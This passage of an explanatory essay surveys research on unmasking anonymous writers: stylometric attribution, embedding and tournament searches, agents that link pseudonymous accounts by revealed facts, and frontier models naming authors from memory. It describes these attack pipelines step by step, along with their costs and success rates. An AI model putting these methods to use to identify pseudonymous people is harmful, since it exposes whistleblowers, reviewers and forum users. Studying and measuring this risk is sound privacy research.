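The result is less clear than its fame suggests. Rowling was the closest match in half of the 44 comparisons, and the character sequences, which Juola considers very accurate, favoured McDermid. But Rowling was the only candidate who came first or second on every feature. Juola estimated that an unrelated author would have a 50% chance of doing that on any one feature, and so a 1 in 16 chance on all four. He admits that this calculation assumes the features are independent, although all four come from the same book.

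Even if we accept the 1 in 16 figure, it makes Rowling at most 16 times more likely to be the author than before the test. If the tip alone gave her a 50% chance of being Galbraith, the test raises the probability to about 94%. If she had been just one of 1,000 novelists who might have written the book, the probability would still be below 2%. So most of the evidence came from the tip. Juola himself wrote that the test showed only that she was the most likely of the four candidates. That was enough for the newspaper to ask her agent whether she was Galbraith.

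A month later, Juola told readers of Scientific American that whistleblowers were safe for now, because nobody could feasibly check every possible author of a text.

### A hundred thousand bloggers

There was already some evidence against that reassurance. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) had searched among 100,000 blogs, whereas earlier studies that relied only on style had managed about 300 authors. They took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program work out which blog they came from. The program measured about 1,200 features of each post, including function words, capital letters and grammatical structure, but excluding words that would reveal the subject.

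The first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among the top 20 guesses 35% of the time. Random guessing would have been right once in 100,000 attempts. The first guess was right 30–35% of the time when there were 40 to 50 known posts per blog instead of the average 20, and Ruth has about 300 known posts.

The researchers also let the program decline to answer when it was unsure. This raised precision, the share of its answers that were correct, from 20% to over 80%. Recall, the share of all bloggers it correctly identified, fell only by half, to 10%.

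The searches were harder when the anonymous posts came from a different blog by the same person. The researchers tested this with about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on their Google profiles, and the first guess was right about 12% of the time. This test is closer to the case of someone who blogs about cooking and writes anonymously about politics. Ruth's essay covers much the same subjects as her blog, so the earlier figure for posts from the same blog may fit her better, although she probably writes more carefully in an essay than in a weekly post.

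### Letting a network choose the features

Narayanan and colleagues chose in advance which features their program would measure. In newer systems, a neural network learns from examples which features distinguish authors. It converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers treated as a point in space, and places texts by the same person near each other. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, the best known of these systems.

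Researchers trained the main version of one neural network on comments by a million Reddit users. At each training step, the network converted two sets of comments from each of 128 users into 512 numbers per set. Its weights were then adjusted to make the numbers more similar for sets from the same user and less similar for sets from different users. The trained network can compare writing by people who were not in its training data, because it has learned a general measure of similarity instead of a description of each author.

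The researchers tested how often the right author was among the eight closest matches. The Reddit version succeeded for 66% of Reddit users, 69% of Amazon reviewers and 42% of fan fiction authors. A version trained on Amazon reviews did better on Amazon, at 83%, but found only 24% of Reddit users. Amazon reviewers tend to keep to the same kinds of product, so a network can do well there by learning what each person reviews. Reddit users write about more varied subjects, which forces the network to rely more on style. However, according to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

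The 512 numbers are hard to match to particular writing habits, and this matters if someone has to justify an accusation. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compared LUAR and other networks with Gram2vec, a system whose features people can read. Gram2vec did better than chance but consistently worse than the networks.

LUAR is still in use. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six embedding models and singled out a version of LUAR, and *PersonalBench* (2026) tested LUAR on blog posts. A common measure of such systems is the probability that two texts by the same author get a higher similarity score than two texts by different authors. On the blog posts, this was 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 for groups of five. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, 0.96 means that about 40 other people would, on average,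 score higher than the real author. With single posts, about 240 would. An embedding is therefore better at shortening a list of candidates than at picking the author from it.

### The first tests of prompted models

A chatbot can compare two texts that a user pastes in, without any special training. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested how well this worked on emails, blogs, film reviews, newspaper articles and research papers.

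One test required models to classify pairs of Guardian opinion pieces by whether the same journalist had written both. To stop the models from relying on topic, the researchers paired articles on different topics when the author was the same, and articles on the same topic when the authors differed. GPT-4-turbo's precision was 90% when three quarters of the pairs had the same author, and 46% when only a quarter did. In the second case it still identified about half of the same-author pairs, but there were many more different-author pairs it could misclassify. Another model, Baichuan2, classified almost every pair as having the same author.

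GPT-4-turbo did better when it could choose from several texts. Given a machine-learning paper and 49 others by five authors, it picked one by the same author 70% of the time, against 18% for random guessing. When the researchers told it to ignore the topic, its accuracy fell to 53%. Both figures come from only ten sets of papers and varied a lot between sets.

Larger pools of papers exceeded some models' context windows, so Wen and colleagues first used an embedding to narrow 200 papers to the 50 most similar. The embedding's top choice was right 10% of the time. Having a language model then choose from the 50 was promising, but it required a capable model. The first choice of Kimi, a Chinese model, was right half the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was right only 2% of the time.

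### A knockout tournament among texts

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, extended this idea to tens of thousands of texts. Their method searches a pool for other texts by the same author as the target text. The pool doesn't need to be labeled by author, but the method produces a name only if one of the texts it finds is signed.

For the largest pool, the procedure works like this:

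1. An embedding compares the target with every text in the pool and keeps the 2,000 most similar.
2. The program shuffles these and divides them into groups of ten. A language model reads the target and one group at a time, and picks the two texts most likely to be by the same author. The other eight drop out.
3. The program regroups the survivors and repeats the selection until no more than 20 are left.
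4. It runs the whole tournament five times with new random groups and adds up the points that each text has won.

Each tournament narrows 2,000 texts to 400, then 80, then 16. The winner of a group gets 2 points in the first round, 10 in the second and 50 in the third, and the runner-up gets half as many. A text that wins all three of its groups earns 62 points. If the model makes a bad choice in one tournament, the real match can still win the others. One tournament cost about a dollar and took two or three minutes.

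The table shows how often the final list contained at least one text by the right author.

| Texts | Pool | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous peer reviews | 147,367 reviews in the full collection | 28% | 44% |
| Blog posts | 15,000 posts by 1,500 people | 74% | 94% |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 8,700 emails by 174 people | 74% | 88% |
| Machine-learning papers | about 24,000 papers by 1,500 authors | 66% | 92% |

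The peer reviews are the most realistic test, because nobody outside the conference knows who wrote them. Nine reviewers volunteered 25 test cases and reported which of the reviews on the resulting lists were their own. The 44% success rate represents only 11 cases, so the true rate could easily be 30% or 60%. But random picks would have succeeded about once in 770 attempts, so even a few successes in 25 cases can't be luck. An attacker would get a list of 20 anonymous reviews, with perhaps one or two by the right person.

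The other results are higher partly because the task is easier. Each email has 49 others by the same person in the pool, so a random choice of 20 would contain one of them about 11% of the time. For the papers, a match with any co-author counted as a success.

The tournament contributes a lot to the method's accuracy. When Zhang and Zhang scored the blog posts in a single round without eliminating any, the right author was in the top 20 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the full method. On sets of papers by five authors, the tournament's first choice was right 60% of the time using Qwen1.5-72B. The same model was right 13% of the time in AIDBench, which gave it all the papers at once.

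The large searches used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model from early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so the figures are more likely to understate than overstate what the method can do in December 2026. For Ruth, the attack would be simple to set up. Somebody would add her blog to a pool of writing about the water industry, and each of her 300 posts would give the method a chance to find a match that carries her name.

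### Adding measurements to a model's judgement

A different pair of researchers, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined old-fashioned counting with a language model. Their agent, a program in which the model GPT-4.1 can search the web and use other tools, looks for the author of a news article. It works out the article's subject, date and likely place of publication, draws up a list of possible authors, collects samples of their work and compares them with the article. (It can also advise the author on how to disguise the text.)

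Ordinary software measures features of the article and the candidate's writing, such as average word and sentence length, punctuation, the number of function words, and the share of words that occur only once. The model rates the tone and describes the style of each, then uses all of this information to estimate how likely they are to match. Without the measurements and with only a few samples per candidate, the model repeatedly rated two articles as very different in style, even when both were ordinary formal news reports.

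The researchers used two large collections of journalism, one with more than 2.5 million articles and over 13,000 named authors. In the easier test, the agent had to recognise articles by one journalist in a set where half were by other people. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Samples of the journalist's work | Model alone | Model with measurements |
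|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.654 | 0.674 |
| 200 | 0.699 | 0.801 |
| 500 | 0.681 | 0.827 |

Ten samples give only a rough idea of someone's habits, so the measurements help little. Improvement levelled off at around 300 samples, the size of Ruth's blog. The score fell to 0.595 when the agent had to tell three journalists apart and to 0.363 with ten journalists, so choosing from even a short list is considerably harder than checking a single suspect.

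In the harder test, the agent started without a list of candidates, and finding them was the main obstacle. When it used the web and the model's own knowledge, only 1.2% of its lists of 20 names included the real author, and it identified no authors correctly. The researchers then gave it a prepared database of journalists and their work, from which they had deliberately left out some authors. With this database, 78% of the lists included the real author, but the agent's first choice was right only 7.8% of the time, and the real author was among its top three 15.6% of the time.

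Anyone who trusted the agent's first answer would have accused the wrong journalist more than nine times out of ten. News articles are an unusually hard case, because editors remove many personal writing habits and reporters aim for a similar tone. An outspoken blogger should be easier to recognise.

### When the author is not on the list

Researchers call a test "closed-set" if the real author is certain to be among the candidates and "open-set" if not. Most of the impressive figures come from closed-set tests. Narayanan and colleagues always included the right blog among the candidates, and the tournament's blog and email tests always included another text by the same person.

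Mosteller and Wallace's formula can't show that the true author is missing from the list of candidates. Suppose John Jay, the third author of the Federalist Papers, had written the invented paper in the table above. With the same word counts, the formula would still give odds of 6,800 to 1 for Madison over Hamilton. Those odds would be correct as a comparison of the two men, but they wouldn't show whether either of them wrote the paper. Delta has the same limitation, because one candidate always has the lowest score, even if none of them wrote the text. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How linguistic detectives outed JK Rowling crime novelist*, Juola said that his test carried the risk of any police line-up, in which a witness may pick out somebody who merely looks like the culprit.

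An investigator can reduce the risk by requiring a minimum level of similarity before accepting any name. The right level depends on how similar unrelated people's writing is, and people in the same profession who write about the same subject can write very similarly. It is therefore sensible to test the method on texts by other water engineers who aren't on the list and count how often it still returns a name.

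Ruth's manager would probably draw up his list from the employees whose writing he can find, which means those who blog. If another engineer had written the T. Marsh essay and had published nothing else, that engineer wouldn't be on the list, and the closest match might well be Ruth.

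## Linking a pseudonymous account to a person by the facts it reveals

An investigator can work out who is behind an account from the facts it reveals. If the writer keeps greyhounds, complains about a new tram line and once worked in Leeds, the investigator looks for a person who fits all three. This used to take so long that hardly anyone did it without a strong reason. Language models do it in minutes, and they rely much more on what people say than on their style.

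### Films that few people have rated

Privacy researchers first worried about the kinds of facts that appear on official forms. Lermen and colleagues cite computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. A company that removed such details from its records could still believe the records were anonymous.

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, with dates but without names, for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how little an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

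Their program compares the few ratings the outsider knows with every record in the data. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a blockbuster:

weight of a film = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

A film with 50 ratings therefore counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. The program scores each record by adding up the weighted agreement in ratings and dates, and picks the highest-scoring record only if it is well ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise it returns no match. This precaution was needed because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the right record was often missing.

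Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough, and a colleague could learn that much in a conversation.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on the website IMDb, and found two of them in the Netflix data. The trial was too small to show how many subscribers were at risk, but both matches were far too close to be coincidences. One man's Netflix ratings suggested political and religious views that his public ratings did not reveal.

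AI agents can now repeat this attack from a plain description of the task. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two slightly inaccurate ratings and a pool of 1,000 subscribers. GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% for the older formula. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. Language models thus add fairly little when the data are already in a table, but most of what people reveal about themselves online is not organized that way.

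### From a road junction to Melbourne

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine models could infer personal traits from 520 Reddit profiles. In one of the paper's examples, a forum user complains about a nasty junction on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 concluded that the user lived there.

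The researchers first read the profiles and noted up to eight traits for each user, including age, occupation, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95% of the time. It agreed with them most often on sex (98%) and least often on income (63%). The researchers did not ask the Reddit users whether these traits were correct, so the figures measure agreement with careful human readers. They estimated that the model did the work 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost.

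They then ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring a commenter's location fell only from 86% to 55%. Such a tool deletes "Melbourne" but can easily miss indirect clues to the city, such as a mention of a hook turn.

A few inferred traits may be enough to identify somebody. Suppose a forum user lives in a town of 250,000 people in a country of 64 million. If one person in 2,000 is a vet, the town has about 125 of them, and if one in 60 of those has twins, only about two people fit. The calculation assumes that being a vet has nothing to do with having twins, and somebody still has to find a list of the town's vets. But none of the three facts seems risky to mention. Looking back at the Netflix work in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) describe a handful of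 such data points as equivalent to an identifier. They point out that 33 bits of information would single out anyone on Earth, and the vet in this example has revealed about 25.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Staab and colleagues stopped at the description of a person. Lermen and colleagues had models go on to find the person, or another account of theirs, and divided the work into four stages:

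1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals, such as jobs, places, interests and details that slipped out in passing.
2. **Search.** A program compares embeddings of these summaries and retrieves the most similar candidates. This reduces tens of thousands of candidates to between 15 and 100.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the people on this shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest. In some of the tests it could also reject them all, and a second model checked the choice.
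4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match receives a confidence score, and the researchers keep only those above a cut-off.

Language models differ most from the Netflix formula in the third stage. In an invented example from the paper, someone rates a film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor's fight on a rooftop. One candidate gave the film 8 and another gave it 6, so both ratings are equally close. But the second candidate also mentions the actor and the rooftop, so the model chooses that one.

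Writing style could in principle help at any stage, and the researchers suggest combining the two approaches in future. But in their largest test on Reddit, the summaries listed lasting traits such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby, and left out features like a sarcastic tone because too many people share them. Ko and colleagues report one case in which an agent recognised a scientist partly by a phrase that also appeared on the scientist's public profile.

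### How many people the method found

In their most realistic task, Lermen and colleagues gave each agent a summary of one Hacker News user's posts and asked it to find out who the user was. The agents could search the web freely, had no list of candidates and did not follow the four stages. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they knew the right answers. They removed names, usernames and personal web addresses from the summaries, but left in universities, interests and the names of colleagues.

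The agents correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Including failed attempts, the cost per correct identification was between $1.50 and $6.

On Reddit, the results depended on what people wrote about. The agents identified 13 of 25 users of academic forums and gave five wrong names. They identified only nine of 36 people who had asked a software engineering forum for comments on their CVs, and gave one wrong name. Once the direct identifiers were removed, most of what many of these people had written could have been written by another programmer.

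The researchers used the four stages in three larger tests, in which the right candidate was always in the pool. The table compares the results with those of the Netflix method, which the researchers adapted to each task.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person on LinkedIn | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
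| Match film fans across Reddit communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The first test was to find a known person's account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might try to do. The Netflix method was limited to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and companies. It ranked the right account first for 5% of people but gave no reliable way to separate these matches from its mistakes, so hardly any survived a strict cut-off. At 99% precision, the embedding alone reached 4.4% recall, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%.

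The comparison is fairer in the film test because both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates, which a model had extracted from users' comments. Each user had posted in Reddit's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and the task was to match each user's two sets of posts. Overall recall was low because almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places.

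| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Even these figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers left out everyone who had no film in common between the two sets. But the table is the clearest evidence that each further detail increases the risk. Someone who discusses ten of the same films in both places is about 15 times as likely to be found as someone who discusses one.

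For the third test, the researchers split the comments of 5,000 active Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, each with at least 100 comments. They left a year between the two so that the parts couldn't be matched by the news they discussed. This resembles the case of someone who abandons an account and later opens a new one. The method did much better here than with the film fans because it could use everything people had written about. Ranking the proposed matches by comparing them in pairs almost doubled recall at 99% precision, from 20.3% to 38.4%.

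### Larger pools and people who aren't in them

A pool of 10,000 is small compared with Reddit, so Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes. At 90% precision, recall fell only 13 percentage points, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The second figure depends on a straight line holding for a pool a thousand times larger than any they tried, so it's little more than a guess.

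The researchers also ran 5,000 searches on the Reddit histories for people who had no match in the pool, which is probably the most common case in practice. They estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

This estimate is much less certain than it sounds. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, the method could name somebody in at most about one in a million of the searches without a match, and 5,000 searches are too few to measure a rate that low. In effect, the result is that the method made no mistakes of this kind in 5,000 attempts at the strictest setting. That is impressive, but the true error rate could still be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

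### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about how they used AI. The 125 scientists interviewed had each described a recent research project, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing the interviews. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the scientists had discussed published work. Li then had a model with web search look for the publications.

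The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the six publications were theses, which identify the interviewee outright because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Often no single answer was enough to identify the scientist, but the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out one detail after another.

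Lermen and colleagues then ran an agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identifications in the same collection, though they can't tell whether these are the same people as Li's six. No answer key exists for any of these studies, so all the counts depend on the researchers' own judgement of the evidence.

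Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li wrote to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the scientists had to guess which details would identify them, and they probably didn't expect a few sentences about a method or an instrument to do so. Li adds that the risk may grow, because some of the projects they described had not yet been published.

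### Has practical obscurity ended?

Many pseudonymous accounts have stayed anonymous only because nobody would spend a day investigating them. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and conclude that it no longer holds. They argue that models make investigation cheaper, not that models notice things a skilled investigator would miss. For $1,000, an employer could have a web agent investigate 250 to 1,000 accounts, including many that nobody would have hired a detective to investigate. The researchers used models from late 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

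A reader of *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* pointed out that the change is greatest for people who relied on being too unimportant to investigate, since dissidents and other obvious targets already had to be careful about every detail they revealed. Another reader wrote that language models give any nosy stranger "the eyes of a twitter mob", in a comment under the summary that Lermen and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong.

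The main objection is that the people in the tests weren't hiding. The Hacker News users had linked their profiles to their real names, and the researchers had split each Reddit account in two. Someone who opens a second account to keep a secret will probably avoid mentioning the same dog, job and town in both. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high.

A commenter on the summary by Lermen and colleagues considered the interviews the closest thing to a proper test, because Anthropic had redacted them. The agent identified nine of the 33 interviewed scientists it tried to identify, or 7% of all 125. But scientists who describe their own projects to an interviewer are unusually easy to look up.

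Results for ordinary chatbot conversations are lower still. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations selected for their private content, and it identified one person. They say their case studies can't show how often this would happen. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a chatbot company could use earlier conversations to recognise users who wrote to it through an anonymising service. They traced at least one conversation for 50–75% of the users in a collection of coding chats, but for at most about 10% in a collection of general chats. At those settings, they also wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't in the collection.

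Lermen and colleagues reply that their method's precision should stay high even if its recall falls, because they see no reason for a cautious method to make more wrong guesses about average internet users than about the people in their tests. That is plausible, since a user who reveals little also gives the model fewer coincidences that could mislead it. But precision can still fall sharply when the model is used on careful people, because it makes fewer right guesses about them. If the web agents had found only 34 of the 338 Hacker News users and still given 25 wrong names, their precision would have been 58% instead of 90%.

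The evidence supports a narrower claim than the researchers make. Practical obscurity has largely ended for people who have posted for years about their work, town and hobbies without much thought, and who can be found elsewhere under their own names. Nobody has measured how much obscurity remains for people who are careful to share few such details. Lermen and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because if it could, a model probably could too.

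Ruth Hallam would be fairly hard to identify this way. Her essay names no employer or town, and T. Marsh has no other posts for a model to combine it with. The essay does show that its author has inside knowledge of treatment works, and Ruth's blog would turn up in any search for water engineers who write in public. Her risk then depends on how many examples the essay shares with the blog. One well-known inquiry report would be weak evidence, just as a single popular film would be. If she also reuses an anecdote about a failed pump and an unusual comparison with Danish water prices, the evidence is much stronger.

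A successful match also makes any pseudonym the person adopts later easier to trace. Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine a Netflix subscriber called Alice, whose whole viewing history has become public under her name. If she takes the new pseudonym "Ecila", she can't say much about the films she rated as Alice without being identified.

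## Naming the author of a single text from a model's memory

Unlike linking accounts by facts, which requires web searches or a large collection of other people's posts, naming an author from a model's memory takes only one text and one question, so anyone who can open a chatbot can try it. Journalists and bloggers did so in the spring of 2026, and their results were striking but hard to generalise from. In November, a study of more than 18,000 texts showed that models could name authors this way and were still getting better at it.

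### Five texts by one journalist

Kelsey Piper tests new AI models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. According to FlowingData, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to get every answer right. The table shows the names the models gave for five texts she describes in The Argument.

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column, 125 words | Kelsey Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
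| Report on a pupil's progress | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Draft of a fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | not reported |

The column was about a Ukrainian television series, and Piper is known for political columns. The other texts are more surprising. She had written about education before, but the progress report discussed a child's sentences about Pokémon, and she had never published a film review. The college essay was 15 years old, and she finds its style embarrassing. But it described a debating competition, and Piper accepts that the models may have used that clue.

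A week earlier, the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the film review to someone else. Anthropic released the two versions ten weeks apart. One text is weak evidence of a sudden improvement, but ChatGPT's two correct answers suggest that Anthropic's model was not the only one gaining the ability.

The model probably didn't identify Piper from her account details, since it also named her on a friend's computer and through the API. She had already used incognito mode, with memory of earlier conversations off and no information about herself in the settings.

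The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who have published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same circle of friends. When she gave it one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it suggested two other members of the channel, one of them Piper herself. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends, and it mistook a different friend for yet another member of the circle.

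Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their social group. Friends also share opinions, jokes and favourite subjects, so the content may have contributed just as much to the model's error. Either way, wrongly naming a writer's friend can do more harm than a random mistake. A manager would probably ignore a stranger's name, but might well believe the name of the writer's closest colleague.

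### Other writers repeat the test

Piper has written online for her entire adult life, so her results are weak evidence about people who write less. Patrick Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. In April 2026 he wrote two paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a grappling sport that he had hardly ever mentioned in public. Opus 4.7 reliably named him, even though he had cleared his custom instructions, removed his name from the settings and used incognito mode.

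Claude had more than Stevens's style to work with, so his description of the test as "a pure stylometric exercise" goes too far. His prompt also mentioned that he had published other writing and that Claude had identified him before. Claude couldn't name him from this introduction alone, so the two paragraphs clearly contributed something. But the introduction ruled out everyone who has never published anything, hinted at an interest in AI, and added about a hundred words of his prose.

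Some AI enthusiasts call this ability "truesight", which a reader defined, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Claude knows who you are*, as identifying people by their writing alone. This reader tested Opus 4.7 on a recent comment, and its first guess was right, although the model gave that guess a probability below 50%. A similar attempt with an earlier model, around Claude Opus 4.1, had failed. Another reader reported that Opus 4.7 identified them as the author of an unpublished story, even though an AI model had written about 40% of it and its style differed from that of their published fiction.

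The most informative reply came from a reader whom the model identified from four texts but not from four others. It succeeded only when the subject was one that the reader was already publicly associated with. The other four texts had the same cadence as the reader's public writing, so a model that relied mainly on style should have recognised them too. Stevens's result suggests instead that the model relies on style, because he chose a subject that had almost no connection with him. The two reports are compatible if the model uses whatever clues a text contains and some writers' styles are more distinctive than others'.

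Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter extracts from her unpublished writing to find out how little text it needed to identify her. In passages from her column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), she reports that it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years ago and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. For a eulogy for her mother, as few as 124 words were enough, even after she had removed some of the more specific biographical details.

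These figures are best read as rough lower limits. If she had chosen a different 124-word passage from the eulogy, it might not have been enough to identify the author. The figures do fit Piper's experience, since her novel also took about four times as many words as her column. A columnist's essays and a eulogy both express the writer's own views and memories, while much of a novel expresses those of invented characters.

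### What the model may already have known

A chatbot application may add the user's name, saved preferences or notes from earlier conversations to the text a user pastes in, and any of these can influence the answer. One reader of Piper's column at first could not reproduce her result, because Opus 4.7 kept suggesting Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias. The reader then noticed that many of the suggested names came from a list of writers in their saved preferences. After they deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Here the account details hid the model's ability to identify the writer, but they could also make a model seem to recognize a writer from the text alone when it had not.

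Desai and colleagues saw the more worrying version in an early run of their study. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to attribute a text by the account's owner, and the model quoted the owner's email address in its answer. A self-test without precautions like Piper's and Stevens's is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that the model recognised the writing.

Another reader of Piper's column suggested that the model names her because she is known for playing this guessing game. If its training data included accounts of her earlier tests, "Kelsey Piper" would be a sensible guess whenever someone asks who wrote an essay. That would also explain why it suggested her as the author of her friend's messages. This tendency can't explain why Opus 4.7 recognised McArdle and Stevens, but it may have made Piper's own results look more impressive than they were. Researchers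 could test for it by giving the model columns by many similar journalists and counting how often it wrongly answers "Kelsey Piper".

Nearly everyone who tried the test used their own writing, and some told the model so. Someone who asks an AI model to recognise their prose is probably a writer with an interest in AI, which narrows the candidates considerably. People who got a startling result also had more reason to post about it than those who got a wrong name.

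### A study of 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing thousands of authors in the same way. They gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, the evidence for it and a confidence score, with a best guess if the model was unsure. The models had to answer from memory. The researchers ran nearly all the tests through the API so that account details couldn't influence the answers.

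Two of the six collections were private. The larger contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers judge papers anonymously. Four of the researchers and two doctoral students contributed the other, which contained 398 reviews for various conferences.

The remaining collections were public but recent. They consisted of 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments. The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names, authors' biographies and similar identifying details from the texts.

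The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author, leaving out the few that it didn't answer.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | not tested | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Researchers' own reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
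| Signed journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML result is the most important, because the collection is by far the largest and the reviewers had good reason to expect anonymity. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for roughly 8,400 reviews. The 55.4% figure includes answers with a shortened first name or a missing middle name, which could occasionally refer to someone else. The researchers checked and found few such cases, and Fable 5.2 still scored 50.1% when the name had to match exactly.

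In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues searched among 100,000 blogs and identified the right author 20% of the time. Fable 5.2 did much better with a single review and no candidate pool. The comparison somewhat favors Fable 5.2, since any ICML review is obviously about machine learning, which excludes almost everyone outside that field. Even so, picking names at random from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would almost never give the right answer.

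Fable 5.2 came first on every collection. Anthropic released it only seven weeks after Opus 5.5, yet it named nearly twice as many Reddit users. The researchers ran it at a higher reasoning setting than Opus 5.5, but when they matched the settings on a sample of Reddit comments, its accuracy barely changed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model itself.

The low scores on the right of the table are weaker evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol costs much less to run than OpenAI's Astra models, which Desai and colleagues tested on detecting AI-written text but not on naming human authors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only model in this part of the study that people can download and run on their own computers. Stronger downloadable models exist, so Flash's 5% on the ICML reviews does not show how well the best of them could do.

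### Journals, stories and Reddit

Fable 5.2's lowest overall score was on the signed journal reviews, but its accuracy was 78% on those from the Nature family of journals, which tend to choose prominent experts as reviewers. Only 90 of the reviews came from these journals, but other models show the same pattern. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 57% of the Nature-family reviews it answered and 13% of the others. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 66% and 14%.

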